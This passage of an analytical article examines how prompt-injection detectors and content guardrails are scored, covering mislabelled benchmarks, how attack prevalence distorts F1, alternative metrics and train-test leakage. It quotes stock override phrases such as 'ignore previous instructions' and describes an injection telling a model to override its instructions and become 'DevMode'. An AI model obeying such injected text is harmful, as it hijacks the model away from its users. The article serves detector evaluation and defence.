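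Gordon and colleagues made a general version of this argument in 2021 and called their correction the disagreement deconvolution. According to Muhumuza and colleagues, Gordon's team showed that standard metrics systematically overstate performance on subjective tasks because they compare a model's output with the combined label rather than with individual annotators' labels.

Overall accuracy also hides where a classifier fails. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a small neural text classifier, on HateXplain's majority labels. Its overall accuracy was 69.1%, but it matched the majority label on 80.1% of the unanimous posts and 57.9% of the disputed ones. Training it on the annotators' split instead of the majority label left accuracy on disputed posts almost unchanged, at 57.7%, and a version with a separate output for each annotator did worse, at 54.5%. Part of the gap between unanimous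 and disputed posts may be impossible to close, because three other annotators could have produced a different majority on a contested post, and no classifier can predict which three people labeled it.

An evaluator can keep the annotators' disagreement and score classifiers against it. On HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues calculated both the usual macro-F1 and a "soft" version that compares the classifier's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label. A classifier trained on majority labels scored 0.699 on the usual macro-F1, against 0.678 for one trained on the annotators' shares. On the soft version, the majority-label classifier scored 0.611, against 0.697 for the other. Each result comes from a single training run, so the two-point gap could be chance, though the nine-point gap is less likely to be.

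A gate still has to block a message or let it through, but knowing how the annotators split lets its operator choose the cut-off. The operator of a children's service might want to block whatever one annotator in three finds abusive, and a dataset that publishes only majority labels can't be used to test that.

### What wrong labels cost a perfect classifier

Now suppose that every item has a right answer and that a perfect classifier always gives it. The test set has 10,000 items, but the labellers marked 10% of the attacks as benign and 1% of the benign items as attacks. The classifier's verdicts are all correct, and this is how it scores:

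| | Half are attacks | 7% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, benign items | 5,000, 5,000 | 700, 9,300 |
| Attacks with the right label (count as true positives) | 4,500 | 630 |
| Attacks labelled benign (count as false positives) | 500 | 70 |
| Benign items labelled as attacks (count as false negatives) | 50 | 93 |
| Measured precision | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Measured recall | 0.989 | 0.871 |
| Measured F1 | 0.942 | 0.885 |

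In general, if a share π of the items are attacks, and the labellers get a share *a* of the attacks and a share *b* of the benign items wrong, the perfect classifier's measured score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi(1-a)}{\pi(2-a) + (1-\pi)b}.$$

The last term explains why the second column is worse. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate among the many benign items produces a large number of false "attacks" relative to the real ones. At a prevalence of 1%, the same error rates would reduce the perfect classifier's F1 to 0.62. The makers of a test set with few attacks therefore need much cleaner benign labels than the makers of a balanced one. (The result is the same if 10% of the items *labelled* as attacks are really benign and 1% of those labelled benign are really attacks. The false positives and false negatives swap places, and F1 weighs them equally.)

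On the balanced test set, a classifier that scores above 0.942 must have agreed with some of the wrong labels. It could learn to do this if the same labellers labelled the training data and made the same mistakes there. Among the top scores in a results table, a higher score may therefore reflect better imitation of the labellers rather than better detection.

### Reviewing only the failures

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, introduces an open guardrail for prompts. The developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which the guardrail disagreed with the benchmark labels. They concluded that the label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), the guardrail was wrong in 648 (45.6%), and 41 were too controversial to settle. Correcting the 731 labels raised the F1 of the smaller model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, from 0.909 to 0.953 and lowered the share of harmful prompts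 it missed from 9.5% to 3.1%.

When the guardrail had passed a prompt labelled harmful, the reviewers judged the label wrong 77% of the time, compared with only 3% when it had flagged a prompt labelled safe. The labels they overturned included "harmful" for "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination".

Reviewing only a guardrail's failures can raise its score but never lower it, because the review can turn errors into correct answers but misses cases where the guardrail's output matched a wrong label. The developers call the corrected figures a conservative lower bound because they did not review every failure, but that would be true only if all the wrong labels were among the failures.

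An invented example shows how much wrong labels can matter. A test set has 5,000 prompts labelled harmful, 500 of which are really harmless, and 5,000 prompts correctly labelled safe. Guardrails X and Y each flag 4,500 of the prompts labelled harmful and 200 of those labelled safe, so their published scores are identical. But X flags 200 of the 500 mislabelled prompts, and Y flags 300.

| F1 | Guardrail X | Guardrail Y |
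|---|---|---|
| On the published labels | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| After correcting only labels that made the guardrail look wrong | 0.957 | 0.947 |
| After correcting every wrong label | 0.935 | 0.913 |

Reviewing only the failures raises both X's and Y's scores. Correcting all the labels raises X's original score slightly but lowers Y's. A review like HaloGuard's would not show whether the guardrail is more like X or Y.

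The policy the reviewers used is a second problem. They judged each case against HaloGuard's own "constitution", a written policy with 2,940 subcategories that the developers had also used to generate the training data. The review therefore measured whether the guardrail followed the rules it had been trained on. But a label is wrong when it breaks the dataset's rules, which can conflict with HaloGuard's. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a bare insult typed at the chatbot is safe because it doesn't ask the model to do anything harmful. ToxicChat, one of the seven benchmarks in the evaluation, is meant to catch such messages. A "toxic" label on one would be an error under HaloGuard's constitution but correct under ToxicChat's rules.

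The developers attribute the lopsided result to cautious annotators who label borderline prompts as harmful. It supports their case that the reviewers upheld nearly all of the guardrail's false alarms as real errors, since reviewers who only wanted to make the guardrail look good could have excused those too. But a constitution narrower than the benchmarks' policies would produce the same pattern, because most disputes would then involve prompts that the benchmark counts as harmful and the constitution doesn't.

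The account of the adjudication omits the reviewers' names, whether they were people or a language model, and any figure for agreement between them. The cases came from two consecutive runs of the benchmark, so some prompts may have been counted twice.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The percentages imply that about 930 of the reviewed failures were missed harmful prompts and 490 were false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 4.3%, 490 false alarms would come from about 11,400 safe prompts. Moving the roughly 716 relabelled prompts into that group would lower the rate to about 3.9%, but the reported rate is 3.2%. Averaging over benchmarks of different sizes might explain the difference. For the larger, 4-billion-parameter model, one table gives error rates of 4.7% on safe prompts and 7.7% on harmful ones, while another gives 3.5% and 9.6%.

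The review is decent evidence that public benchmarks contain hundreds of labels a developer could reasonably dispute, but it only weakly supports the claim that the guardrail's true F1 is 0.953. That figure also can't be compared with rival guardrails' scores, because nobody reviewed the rivals' failures in the same way.

### Relabelling everything, or auditing a sample blind

A fairer check would choose items without regard to any guardrail's output, for example by relabeling the whole dataset. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* for GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, including ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data. Three language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) judged whether each conversation was safe and, if not, which of 15 categories it violated.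 All three agreed on both points for 20,133 conversations, and their answer became the label. Annotators from a data company labeled the other 12,327.

This design doesn't favour any of the guardrails under test, replaces nine sets of rules with one, and directs human effort to the hard cases. Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as human-annotated, but language models alone supplied 62% of its labels. They report reviewing a pilot batch of 200 conversations themselves, followed by daily spot checks of the annotators' work. They give no figure for agreement between annotators, or for how often people would have overturned the models' unanimous labels.

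A unanimous verdict is less reliable when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong about safety 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases and all three are right in 72.9%, so only about one unanimous label in 730 is wrong. But if all three treat some harmless kind of request as dangerous, they will agree on the wrong label every time it appears. Using models from three companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because they were all trained on much the same internet text.

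The other way is to audit a random sample. Shire and Kim audited 200 prompts from PIDS-Bench's hard-benign set, which contains harmless text chosen because it resembles an attack. The first author classified 197 as benign and 3 as not clearly benign. A second annotator then labelled all 200 without seeing the first author's labels or any detector's predictions. The two annotators agreed on 199 prompts, for a kappa of 0.85.

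Shire and Kim treat the single disagreement between the two annotators as the label-error rate, which gives 1 in 200, or 0.5%, with an upper confidence limit of 2.8%. But their kappa implies a higher rate. The first annotator marked three prompts as not benign, so with one disagreement the second must have marked either two or four. Two would give a kappa of 0.80 and four would give 0.85, which matches the reported value. Both annotators therefore rejected the same three prompts, all of which the dataset labels benign, and the second rejected one more. The error rate is then 1.5% to 2%, depending on whether the fourth prompt counts as an error, with an upper limit of about 5%.

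The correction doesn't overturn their main result. The audit was meant to show that wrong labels could not explain the high false-positive rates on this set. Every detector that Shire and Kim trained had a false-positive rate above 30%, and a label error rate of even 5% is far too low to account for that.

However, the audit covered only the hard-benign set. Shire and Kim accepted the source datasets' attack labels in the main test split and did not audit the ordinary benign prompts to the same standard. F1 depends on both, so the scores of 0.98 and above that their best detectors achieved on the main split rest on labels that nobody rechecked for the benchmark.

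### When language models write the labels

Language models now do much of the labelling because they are cheap and people agree only moderately on this kind of text anyway. *Protect*, a guardrail from the company FutureAGI, shows how much they can change a dataset. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) assembled 48,218 text examples of toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection from public datasets and private company data, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro review the labels. It disagreed with 20.9% of them, changing 9,738 from violation to acceptable and 341 from acceptable to violation.

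Avinash and colleagues interpret the changes as corrections, arguing that many of the original labels came from keyword matching and ignored context. They themselves checked samples of the changes. Some of the sources probably had such labels, but the data also included labels that ToxicChat's researchers had assigned by hand. Where Gemini changed those, it may have been applying a different policy rather than correcting errors. The published totals aren't broken down by source, so the number of hand-assigned labels that Gemini changed is unknown.

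Gemini's relabelling covered both the training and the test examples, so Protect was trained and scored on Gemini's labels. Its competitors, including WildGuard and GPT-4.1, were scored on the same test labels without having been trained on Gemini's labels. If Gemini consistently departs from the original dataset's rules, for example by labelling dark humour as acceptable, Protect can learn to do the same and gain points, while a competitor that follows those rules loses them. Some of Protect's lead may therefore come from agreement with Gemini. A test on labels from people who had not seen Gemini's answers would show how much.

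A similar advantage can arise in GuardZoo, which uses 80% of the conversations from seven of its nine sources as training data. A guardrail trained on them learns to label as the three labelling models do, and the same three models produced most of the test labels.

A model can also influence a test set that people label. For ToxiREX, GPT-4o screened the Reddit threads and kept the roughly 10% it classified as toxic. Native or fluent speakers then labelled test comments from those threads. If GPT-4o misses some kind of veiled insult, the annotators never saw threads whose only toxicity was of that kind. A guardrail that misses the same insults would then look better on this test than it is. The problem is worse for the training set of 125,000 comments, which GPT-4o both selected and labelled.

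Model-written labels can still be useful. They can be more consistent than labels from tired crowd workers, and a small human audit can measure how accurate they are. If people relabel 300 randomly chosen items without seeing the model's answers and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. For GuardZoo, that would mean checking about one in 67 of the unanimous labels.

### Do corrected labels change the ranking?

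Labelling errors in real datasets tend to follow a pattern, which can change how classifiers rank. If annotators often mark harmless jokes as harmful, guardrails that block jokes gain an unfair advantage over those that don't. Random errors matter less because they lower every classifier's score by roughly the same amount, leaving the ranking mostly unchanged.

In GuardZoo, Mo and colleagues relabelled all the guardrail data, but their main results use only the new labels, so they don't show whether the old ones ranked the models differently. A clearer test comes from POPE, a computer vision benchmark that tests whether models can tell if a given object appears in a photograph. In *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein rechecked all 500 of its photographs, with two people agreeing on each answer. Among the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% should have been "no" and another 13.8%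 were ambiguous. Among the "no" questions, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. These error rates are close to the 10% and 1% in the worked example above.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. InternVL2.5-26B, which had the highest average F1 on the old labels, fell to tenth place, while a larger model from the same family rose from twelfth to second. InternVL2.5-26B had answered "yes" more readily than most. Its lead in true positives over Ovis2-4B, the new top model, shrank from 108 to 44 because many of its extra "yes" answers had matched labels that were wrong or doubtful. It still had more than twice as many false positives as Ovis2-4B.

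The original scores were close, with only 4.4 points between first place and last. Removing the ambiguous questions also contributed to the change, so label errors alone may not have reordered the models this much. Labeling prompts also often requires judgment, such as deciding whether a joke is abusive, whereas whether a photograph contains a motorcycle is usually a matter of fact.

The mechanism should still apply to guardrails. If a benchmark labels too much text "harmful", correcting the labels will favour guardrails that block less. Competing guardrails often differ by only a few points of F1. A lead of one or two points can hold if the label errors are random, but it is much less secure when the leading guardrail also flags more text than its rivals and nobody has checked the positive labels.

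## How does the share of attacks or toxic text in a test set change F1?

F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test set, even when every label is correct. A classifier that scores 0.92 when half the items are attacks can score 0.03 when one in a thousand is an attack, even though it catches the same share of attacks and blocks the same share of harmless text.

### One classifier, four test sets

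Call the share of attacks in the test set *p* (the prevalence), the classifier's recall *r* and its false-positive rate *f*. Of *N* items, *pN* are attacks, and the classifier catches *prN* of them and misses *p*(1 − *r*)*N*. The other (1 − *p*)*N* items are benign, and it wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*fN* of those. Put these counts into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and *N* cancels:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{2pr + (1-p)f + p(1-r)} = \frac{2pr}{pr + p + (1-p)f}.$$

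Precision is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, 10,000 messages give these results:

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 7% | 630 | 465 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An operator would notice the drop in precision, from nearly every alarm being real in the first row to fewer than one in fifty in the last row.

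The ratio of correct alarms to false ones is *p*/(1 − *p*) times *r*/*f*, where *p* is the share of attacks, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the same precision at the same recall. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example from defences against impersonation. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If only 0.1% of interactions are attacks, it can wrongly interrupt only 0.1% of legitimate ones to reach about the same precision.

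Injection detectors with high F1 scores have the same problem. Shire and Kim calculated the precision of two of their trained detectors at different ratios of benign prompts to injections. The two detectors have almost the same F1 on the main test split, 0.988 and 0.983.

| Benign prompts per injection | DeBERTa: precision | DistilBERT: precision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
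| 999 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

DistilBERT flags about twice as many benign prompts as DeBERTa. These extra false positives lower its F1 substantially when attacks are rare in the test set, but very little when they are common.

Changing the share of attacks can also reverse the ranking of detectors. Detectors A, B and C from the worked example near the start all had an F1 of 0.769 with 30% attacks. With 1% attacks, the cautious detector B scores 0.39, A scores 0.10 and C scores 0.08. With 70% attacks, C scores 0.92, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.78.

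Current models' F1 scores also depend on the share of attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as injection detectors on web pages, half of which contained attacks. On the pages' HTML, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an F1 of 91.6 out of 100 and flagged 14.3% of benign pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 of 86.5 and flagged 4.0%. These figures imply recalls of about 97% and 79%, respectively. If only 1% of pages contained attacks and these rates stayed the same, GPT-6 Astra's F1 would be about 12 and Opus 5.5's about 27.

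All of these calculations assume that *r* and *f* stay the same when the share of attacks changes. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) likewise varies prevalence while the kinds of items in each class stay the same. But real benign traffic may differ from the benign examples in a test set, and then *f* changes too.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls and judge whether an injection has hijacked the agent. One simple detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of benign sessions built to resemble attacks. In a test set with 2% attacks, its precision would be 0.117 if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they all resembled attacks. A precision figure should therefore be reported with both the share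 of attacks and the kind of benign text in the test set.

### The score for flagging everything

A program that flags every item has a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1. The formula then gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{p + p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set, 0.13 when 7% of the examples are attacks, and 0.02 when 1% are. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent-hijacking detectors, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. Flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.28 at the low end of that range and 0.93 at the high end.

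If a test set contains enough attacks, flagging everything can even get a higher F1 than a decent classifier. Fomin's sample of BIPIA, the indirect-injection dataset, is 95% attacks. Flagging everything there gives an F1 of 0.974, while the classifier in the first table, which catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of benign text, would get 0.946.

Few evaluations publish the F1 score for flagging every item. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a report on a commercial detector tested on 12,111 items from 16 public datasets, gives it as 84.44%. Solving 0.8444 = 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of attacks, gives *p* = 0.8444/1.1556 = 0.731, or about 73%. The detector's published precision, recall and false-positive rate imply about the same share.

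Gate's headline F1 is 97.4%, with a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 1.0%. Flagging every input would score an F1 of 84.4%, so that is a better baseline than zero. Gate closes about five sixths of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, which is good, but the gap is only 15.6 points.

The headline precision of 99.6% also comes from a stream in which nearly three in four messages are attacks. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same in traffic with 1% attacks, precision would be 49% and F1 would be 65%. With 0.1% attacks, precision would be 9% and F1 would be 16%.

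Goehausen and Sousa also report a second setting of the detector, with an F1 of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 4.2%. On their data, it looks better than the headline setting. But if attacks made up 1% of the test set, its F1, calculated from their published rates, would be about 32%, half that of the headline setting at that share.

### Test sets with only one class

On an all-attack set such as Fomin's password-game data, a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect F1. For any other classifier, F1 adds no information beyond recall and makes the classifier look better, since a recall of 0.80 becomes an F1 of 0.89.

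When every item in a test set is benign, F1 doesn't show how often a classifier wrongly flags messages. With no attacks to catch, there are no true positives, so F1 is 0 whether the classifier flags one message in a million or all of them. If it flags none, F1 is 0/0, which is undefined.

It makes sense to report recall on a test set that contains only attacks and the false-positive rate on one that contains only benign text. Goehausen and Sousa do this, and leave single-class datasets out of their average F1. The chat messages in PromptShield are also a single class, because Jacob and colleagues define them all as benign. They set each detector's threshold on application data, which includes attacks, and then reported only how many chat messages the detector flagged.

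An evaluator can also merge an all-attack set with an all-benign one and calculate an ordinary F1, but the evaluator then chooses the share of attacks. The first table's classifier gets an F1 of 0.92 on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign messages, and 0.62 if the number of benign messages rises to 20,000.

### How common are attacks and toxic text in real traffic?

Few studies measure how often prompt injection occurs in the wild, and each has an awkward denominator. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They used manual review to separate instructions aimed at a model from tutorials, documentation and news about injection. Of the 20,350 matching pages, 9,676 contained a real injection, or about eight per million URLs searched.

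The true rate is higher, because a keyword search misses injections that don't use the keywords. The pages in a web archive also differ from the pages that agents visit most. If the rate were eight per million, the classifier in the first table would flag 50,000 harmless pages for every seven injections it caught.

Chen and colleagues started from pages that a deployed browser agent had read. They kept about 603,000 pages that an injection classifier had flagged and added a sample of pages that matched keyword patterns. After removing duplicates, they had three language models vote on whether each of the remaining 1.09 million pages contained an injection. The models found injections in 58,036 pages, or 5.3%.

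The 5.3% figure is closer to a precision than a prevalence, because every page in the count was already under suspicion. It suggests that roughly nineteen in twenty of the suspect pages were harmless. If the classifier and the keyword patterns pick out attacks better than chance, the rate over all pages is lower than 5.3%.

Toxic text is much more common, at least in public chatbots. Lin and colleagues reported a share of 7.1% in ToxicChat. In *WildChat* (2024), a study of logged ChatGPT conversations, at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages, but that share includes the classifiers' mistakes. The flagged share equals *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If the two classifiers together had a recall *r* of 90% and a false-positive rate *f* of 5%, the true share *p* would be about 6.4%.

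Yu and colleagues kept a uniform sample of 3,697 real prompts from Chinese institutions' systems, of which 597 (16%) were not benign. They had already screened out duplicates and irrelevant prompts, so the share of non-benign prompts in the raw traffic could be quite different.

Based on these figures, 7% is a reasonable guess for toxicity in an open chatbot but far too high for injections in web pages. An internal company assistant could differ from both. Since operators rarely know their rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of rates. It also notes that operators can raise the effective rate by running checks only at high-value decision points. For example, an email assistant could screen what it has read only when it is about to send something.

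### What to report instead

Yu and colleagues defend F1 as the core metric for safety data because accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. They are right about accuracy, but F1 also depends on the class mix, and several other metrics are designed to avoid this dependence.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign items passed, (*r* + 1 − *f*)/2. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between verdicts and labels when each is coded as 0 or 1. It uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. If *q* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the share of items flagged, then

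$$\mathrm{MCC} = (r-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

Here is how they rate the classifier from the first table:

| Share of attacks | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 7% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.925 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.925 |

Balanced accuracy doesn't change with the share of attacks. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls this property prevalence invariance and explains that it is attractive because a comparison of two classifiers no longer depends on one dataset's class mix. The drawback is that a point of recall always counts the same as a point of false-positive rate, even when attacks are rare. A classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has a balanced accuracy of 0.925, and so does one with a recall of 0.86 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. If 0.1% of messages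 are attacks, the second classifier catches almost as many attacks as the first but flags only about 100 harmless messages in 10,000, compared with 500.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the labels and, by convention, when a classifier gives every text the same verdict, such as by flagging everything. But MCC falls as attacks become rarer, much as F1 does, so MCC scores from test sets with different shares of attacks aren't comparable either.

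ROC AUC, like balanced accuracy, doesn't depend on prevalence, and *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) recommends it for that reason. But the precision an operator sees does change with prevalence. The simple detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested has a ROC AUC of 0.879, but with 2% attacks and the test set's mix of benign sessions, its precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each attack it detects.

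The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) falls when attacks are rarer, so it has to be reported with their prevalence. For the same detector, Abbasi and colleagues calculated an AUPRC of 0.523 with 10% attacks, 0.232 with 2% and 0.156 with 1%. Like ROC AUC, AUPRC averages over thresholds that an operator would never use.

Jacob and colleagues argue for measuring recall at a fixed, very low false-positive rate. Most traffic is benign, so the false-positive rate determines whether a detector is usable. At its default threshold, Meta's PromptGuard flagged 2.9% of the benign items in their benchmark, a rate they doubt any model provider would accept. They therefore compare detectors at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also evaluate detectors at low false-positive rates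 because most real traffic is benign.

Jacob and colleagues' own detector shows why 1% may not be low enough. Suppose that one message in a thousand is an attack:

| False-positive rate | Recall they measured | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 49% |

I would use this table rather than any single F1 score because it shows operators how many more attacks they would miss if they wanted a larger share of alarms to be correct.

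Comparing classifiers at a fixed false-positive rate has weaknesses. The ranking can depend on the rate chosen. When Jacob and colleagues trained two sizes of the same language model, the smaller one caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (70.7% versus 55.6%) but fewer at 0.1% (34.7% versus 40.6%). The method also needs graded scores and many benign items, because a 0.1% rate allows only one false positive per 1,000 benign messages. Someone has to pick the threshold, which raises problems covered in a later section.

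The last remedy is to keep F1 but recalculate it for a stated prevalence. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) does this by giving false positives a different weight. If the test set has a share *p* of attacks and the target share is *p*₀, each false positive counts as

$$\frac{p\,(1-p_0)}{p_0\,(1-p)}$$

false positives. Detector A in the earlier example had 250 true positives, 50 false negatives and 100 false positives, with 30% attacks. To find its F1 at 1%, multiply the false positives by (0.3 × 0.99)/(0.01 × 0.7) = 42.4. F1 is then 500/(500 + 4,243 + 50) = 0.10. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) derives the same correction and shows that the result no longer depends on the test set's own class mix.

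Reweighting doesn't correct for unrepresentative benign text, and it requires the evaluator to specify the share of attacks or toxic text, which may be unknown. If a paper reports recall and the false-positive rate, readers can instead calculate precision and F1 for the share in their own traffic.

### The case for balanced test sets

Evaluators can measure recall more precisely if a test set has a much higher share of attacks than real traffic. If 0.1% of 10,000 test messages are attacks, the set contains only ten. A detector that catches nine of them has a measured recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 5,000 attacks and the same measured recall, the interval extends less than one percentage point either side of 90%.

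This argument is about which items to collect, and it doesn't settle which prevalence to use in the score, because an evaluator can measure recall on thousands of attacks and then reweight to a different prevalence. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks until only 2% of the test items were positive. The confidence interval for one detector's AUPRC was 2.46 times as wide as when they kept every attack and reweighted. Since the width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, discarding attacks widened the interval about as much as losing five sixths of the data would.

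A balanced test set can still have too few benign messages to estimate precision when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector with 90% recall wrongly flags 5 of 5,000 benign messages. Its measured false-positive rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 0.23%. This uncertainty barely affects F1 on the balanced set. But if the results are reweighted to one attack per thousand messages, precision could be anywhere from 28% to 73%, and narrowing that range requires more benign messages.

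## How much of a high score comes from test data that resembles the training data?

Recall and false-positive rates measured on a test set hold for new text only if the test set is about as unfamiliar to the classifier as the new text will be. The test set is usually more familiar, because developers tend to split one collection at random into training and test data, which leaves many test items that closely resemble training items. In Fomin's experiments, a detector had a ROC AUC of 0.996 on a random split but 0.912 on datasets that were not used in its training.

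Leakage occurs when information about the test items reaches a classifier during training. Some of it comes from copied text and is easy to find. Leakage from a dataset's style is much harder to remove.

### Copies and near-copies

If a test example is an exact copy of a training example, the classifier can memorise the answer. Suppose a quarter of the attacks in a test set also appear in the training data, and the classifier catches all of these copies and 80% of the other attacks. Its measured recall is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.85.

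Evaluators sometimes create the copies themselves. Hateful posts are rare, so some hate-speech researchers duplicated them to balance the classes (oversampling) and then ran cross-validation. They divided the data into parts called folds, trained on all but one, tested on that one, and repeated this until every fold had been the test set. If each hateful post appears five times and there are ten folds, the probability that a copy in the test fold has at least one other copy in the training data is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%.

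According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), Arango and colleagues showed in 2019 that oversampling before cross-validation had inflated F1 scores. They also found that features had been extracted from the training and test posts together, which let the test posts influence the classifier. *Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection using Transformer Models* (2021) reports that Arango's team linked near-perfect results on individual English datasets to error-prone methods of this kind. Splitting the data first, then oversampling and extracting features using only the training part, avoids both errors.

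Hashing finds exact copies. A program removes differences in spacing and capitals, calculates a short fingerprint of each text, and looks for fingerprints that match. But changing one word changes the whole fingerprint, so near-copies need another method. Goehausen and Sousa use MinHash, which works like this:

1. Cut each text into overlapping strings of five characters, called shingles.
2. Define the similarity *J* of two texts as the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either (the Jaccard similarity).
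3. Give every shingle a random-looking number with a hash function, and record the smallest number in each text. Two texts have the same smallest number with probability *J*, because any shingle in either text is equally likely to have it, and the smallest numbers match only if that shingle is in both.
4. Repeat with many hash functions, and group texts that match on enough of them.

The last step avoids comparing every pair of texts, of which Goehausen and Sousa's 12,111 items would give 73 million. For example, a program could use 100 hash functions in ten bands of ten, and group two texts if they match on every function in at least one band. The probability of that is

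$$1-(1-J^{10})^{10},$$

which is 99% for texts with a similarity of 0.9, 68% at 0.8 and 1% at 0.5.

Goehausen and Sousa set their similarity cut-off at about 0.8, which is high for short prompts. "Ignore all previous instructions" and "ignore all prior instructions" share 18 of their 35 distinct shingles, for a similarity of 0.51. Training a detector on one and testing it on the other is almost the same as testing it on its training data, but this check would treat the two prompts as unrelated. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that the check can miss paraphrases and plan to add measures that compare meaning.

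A copied passage can also be hard to detect in a long text. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small detector on synthetic documents, some of which contained injections. To check for leakage, Rai compared the four-word sequences in the test attacks with those in the training attacks. About 80% of the test sequences did not appear in the training attacks, and no test document had a similarity above 0.39 to any training document.

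However, the most similar pair contained the same attack, an order to override previous instructions and become "DevMode", placed in a research paper's abstract in one document and in a list of symptoms in the other. The overall similarity was low because the surrounding text differed, even though the words the detector had to recognise were repeated. The detector caught 99.4% of the test attacks, and some of that recall could come from attack phrases that were also in the training data. A better check would compare the injected instructions without the documents around them.

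### Keeping every descendant of one source together

Paraphrasing creates leakage that neither hashing nor MinHash reliably finds. Suppose a developer has a language model write three paraphrases of each attack, then puts a random 80% of the items in the training set. Each attack now has four versions, so if one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

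The developer knows which items share a source, so the remedy is to keep all items from the same source in the same split. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim group each original prompt with its paraphrases and any disguised versions, and assign the whole family to training, validation or test.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes larger families. Each contains a base prompt, a harmless twin on the same topic, versions disguised by role-play or encoding, and translations. A hash reproducibly assigns each family to a split. The developers worry that if a harmful prompt were in the training set and its harmless twin in the test set, the score would measure recognition of the topic rather than of intent. The score could also be too low, since a classifier that had memorised the topic as harmful would wrongly flag the twin.

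Splitting by family doesn't remove similarities in style between training and test data written by the same person or model. One language model wrote the template-derived items in both parts of PIDS-Bench, so Shire and Kim treat recall on the two attack types that rely on these items as an upper bound.

The classifier that scores higher on the ordinary test split can do worse on new subject matter. Shire and Kim had the same language model write new attacks in medical, legal, financial and programming vocabulary. DistilBERT, a small neural classifier, caught at least 99% of the attacks in the first three fields but only 43.5% of those about code. Their word-counting classifier caught 91.6% of the attacks about code. DistilBERT had the higher F1 on the ordinary test split (0.983 to 0.966), but the word-counting classifier had the higher F1 on the new material (0.951 to 0.889).

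Goehausen and Sousa measure the effect of grouping directly by running cross-validation on Gate twice. The first run assigns items to folds individually, and the second keeps near-duplicates and pieces of the same prompt in the same fold. They call the drop in F1 from the first run to the second the leakage premium. The design is good, but they don't publish a value for the premium, and Gate's headline F1 comes from the ungrouped run.

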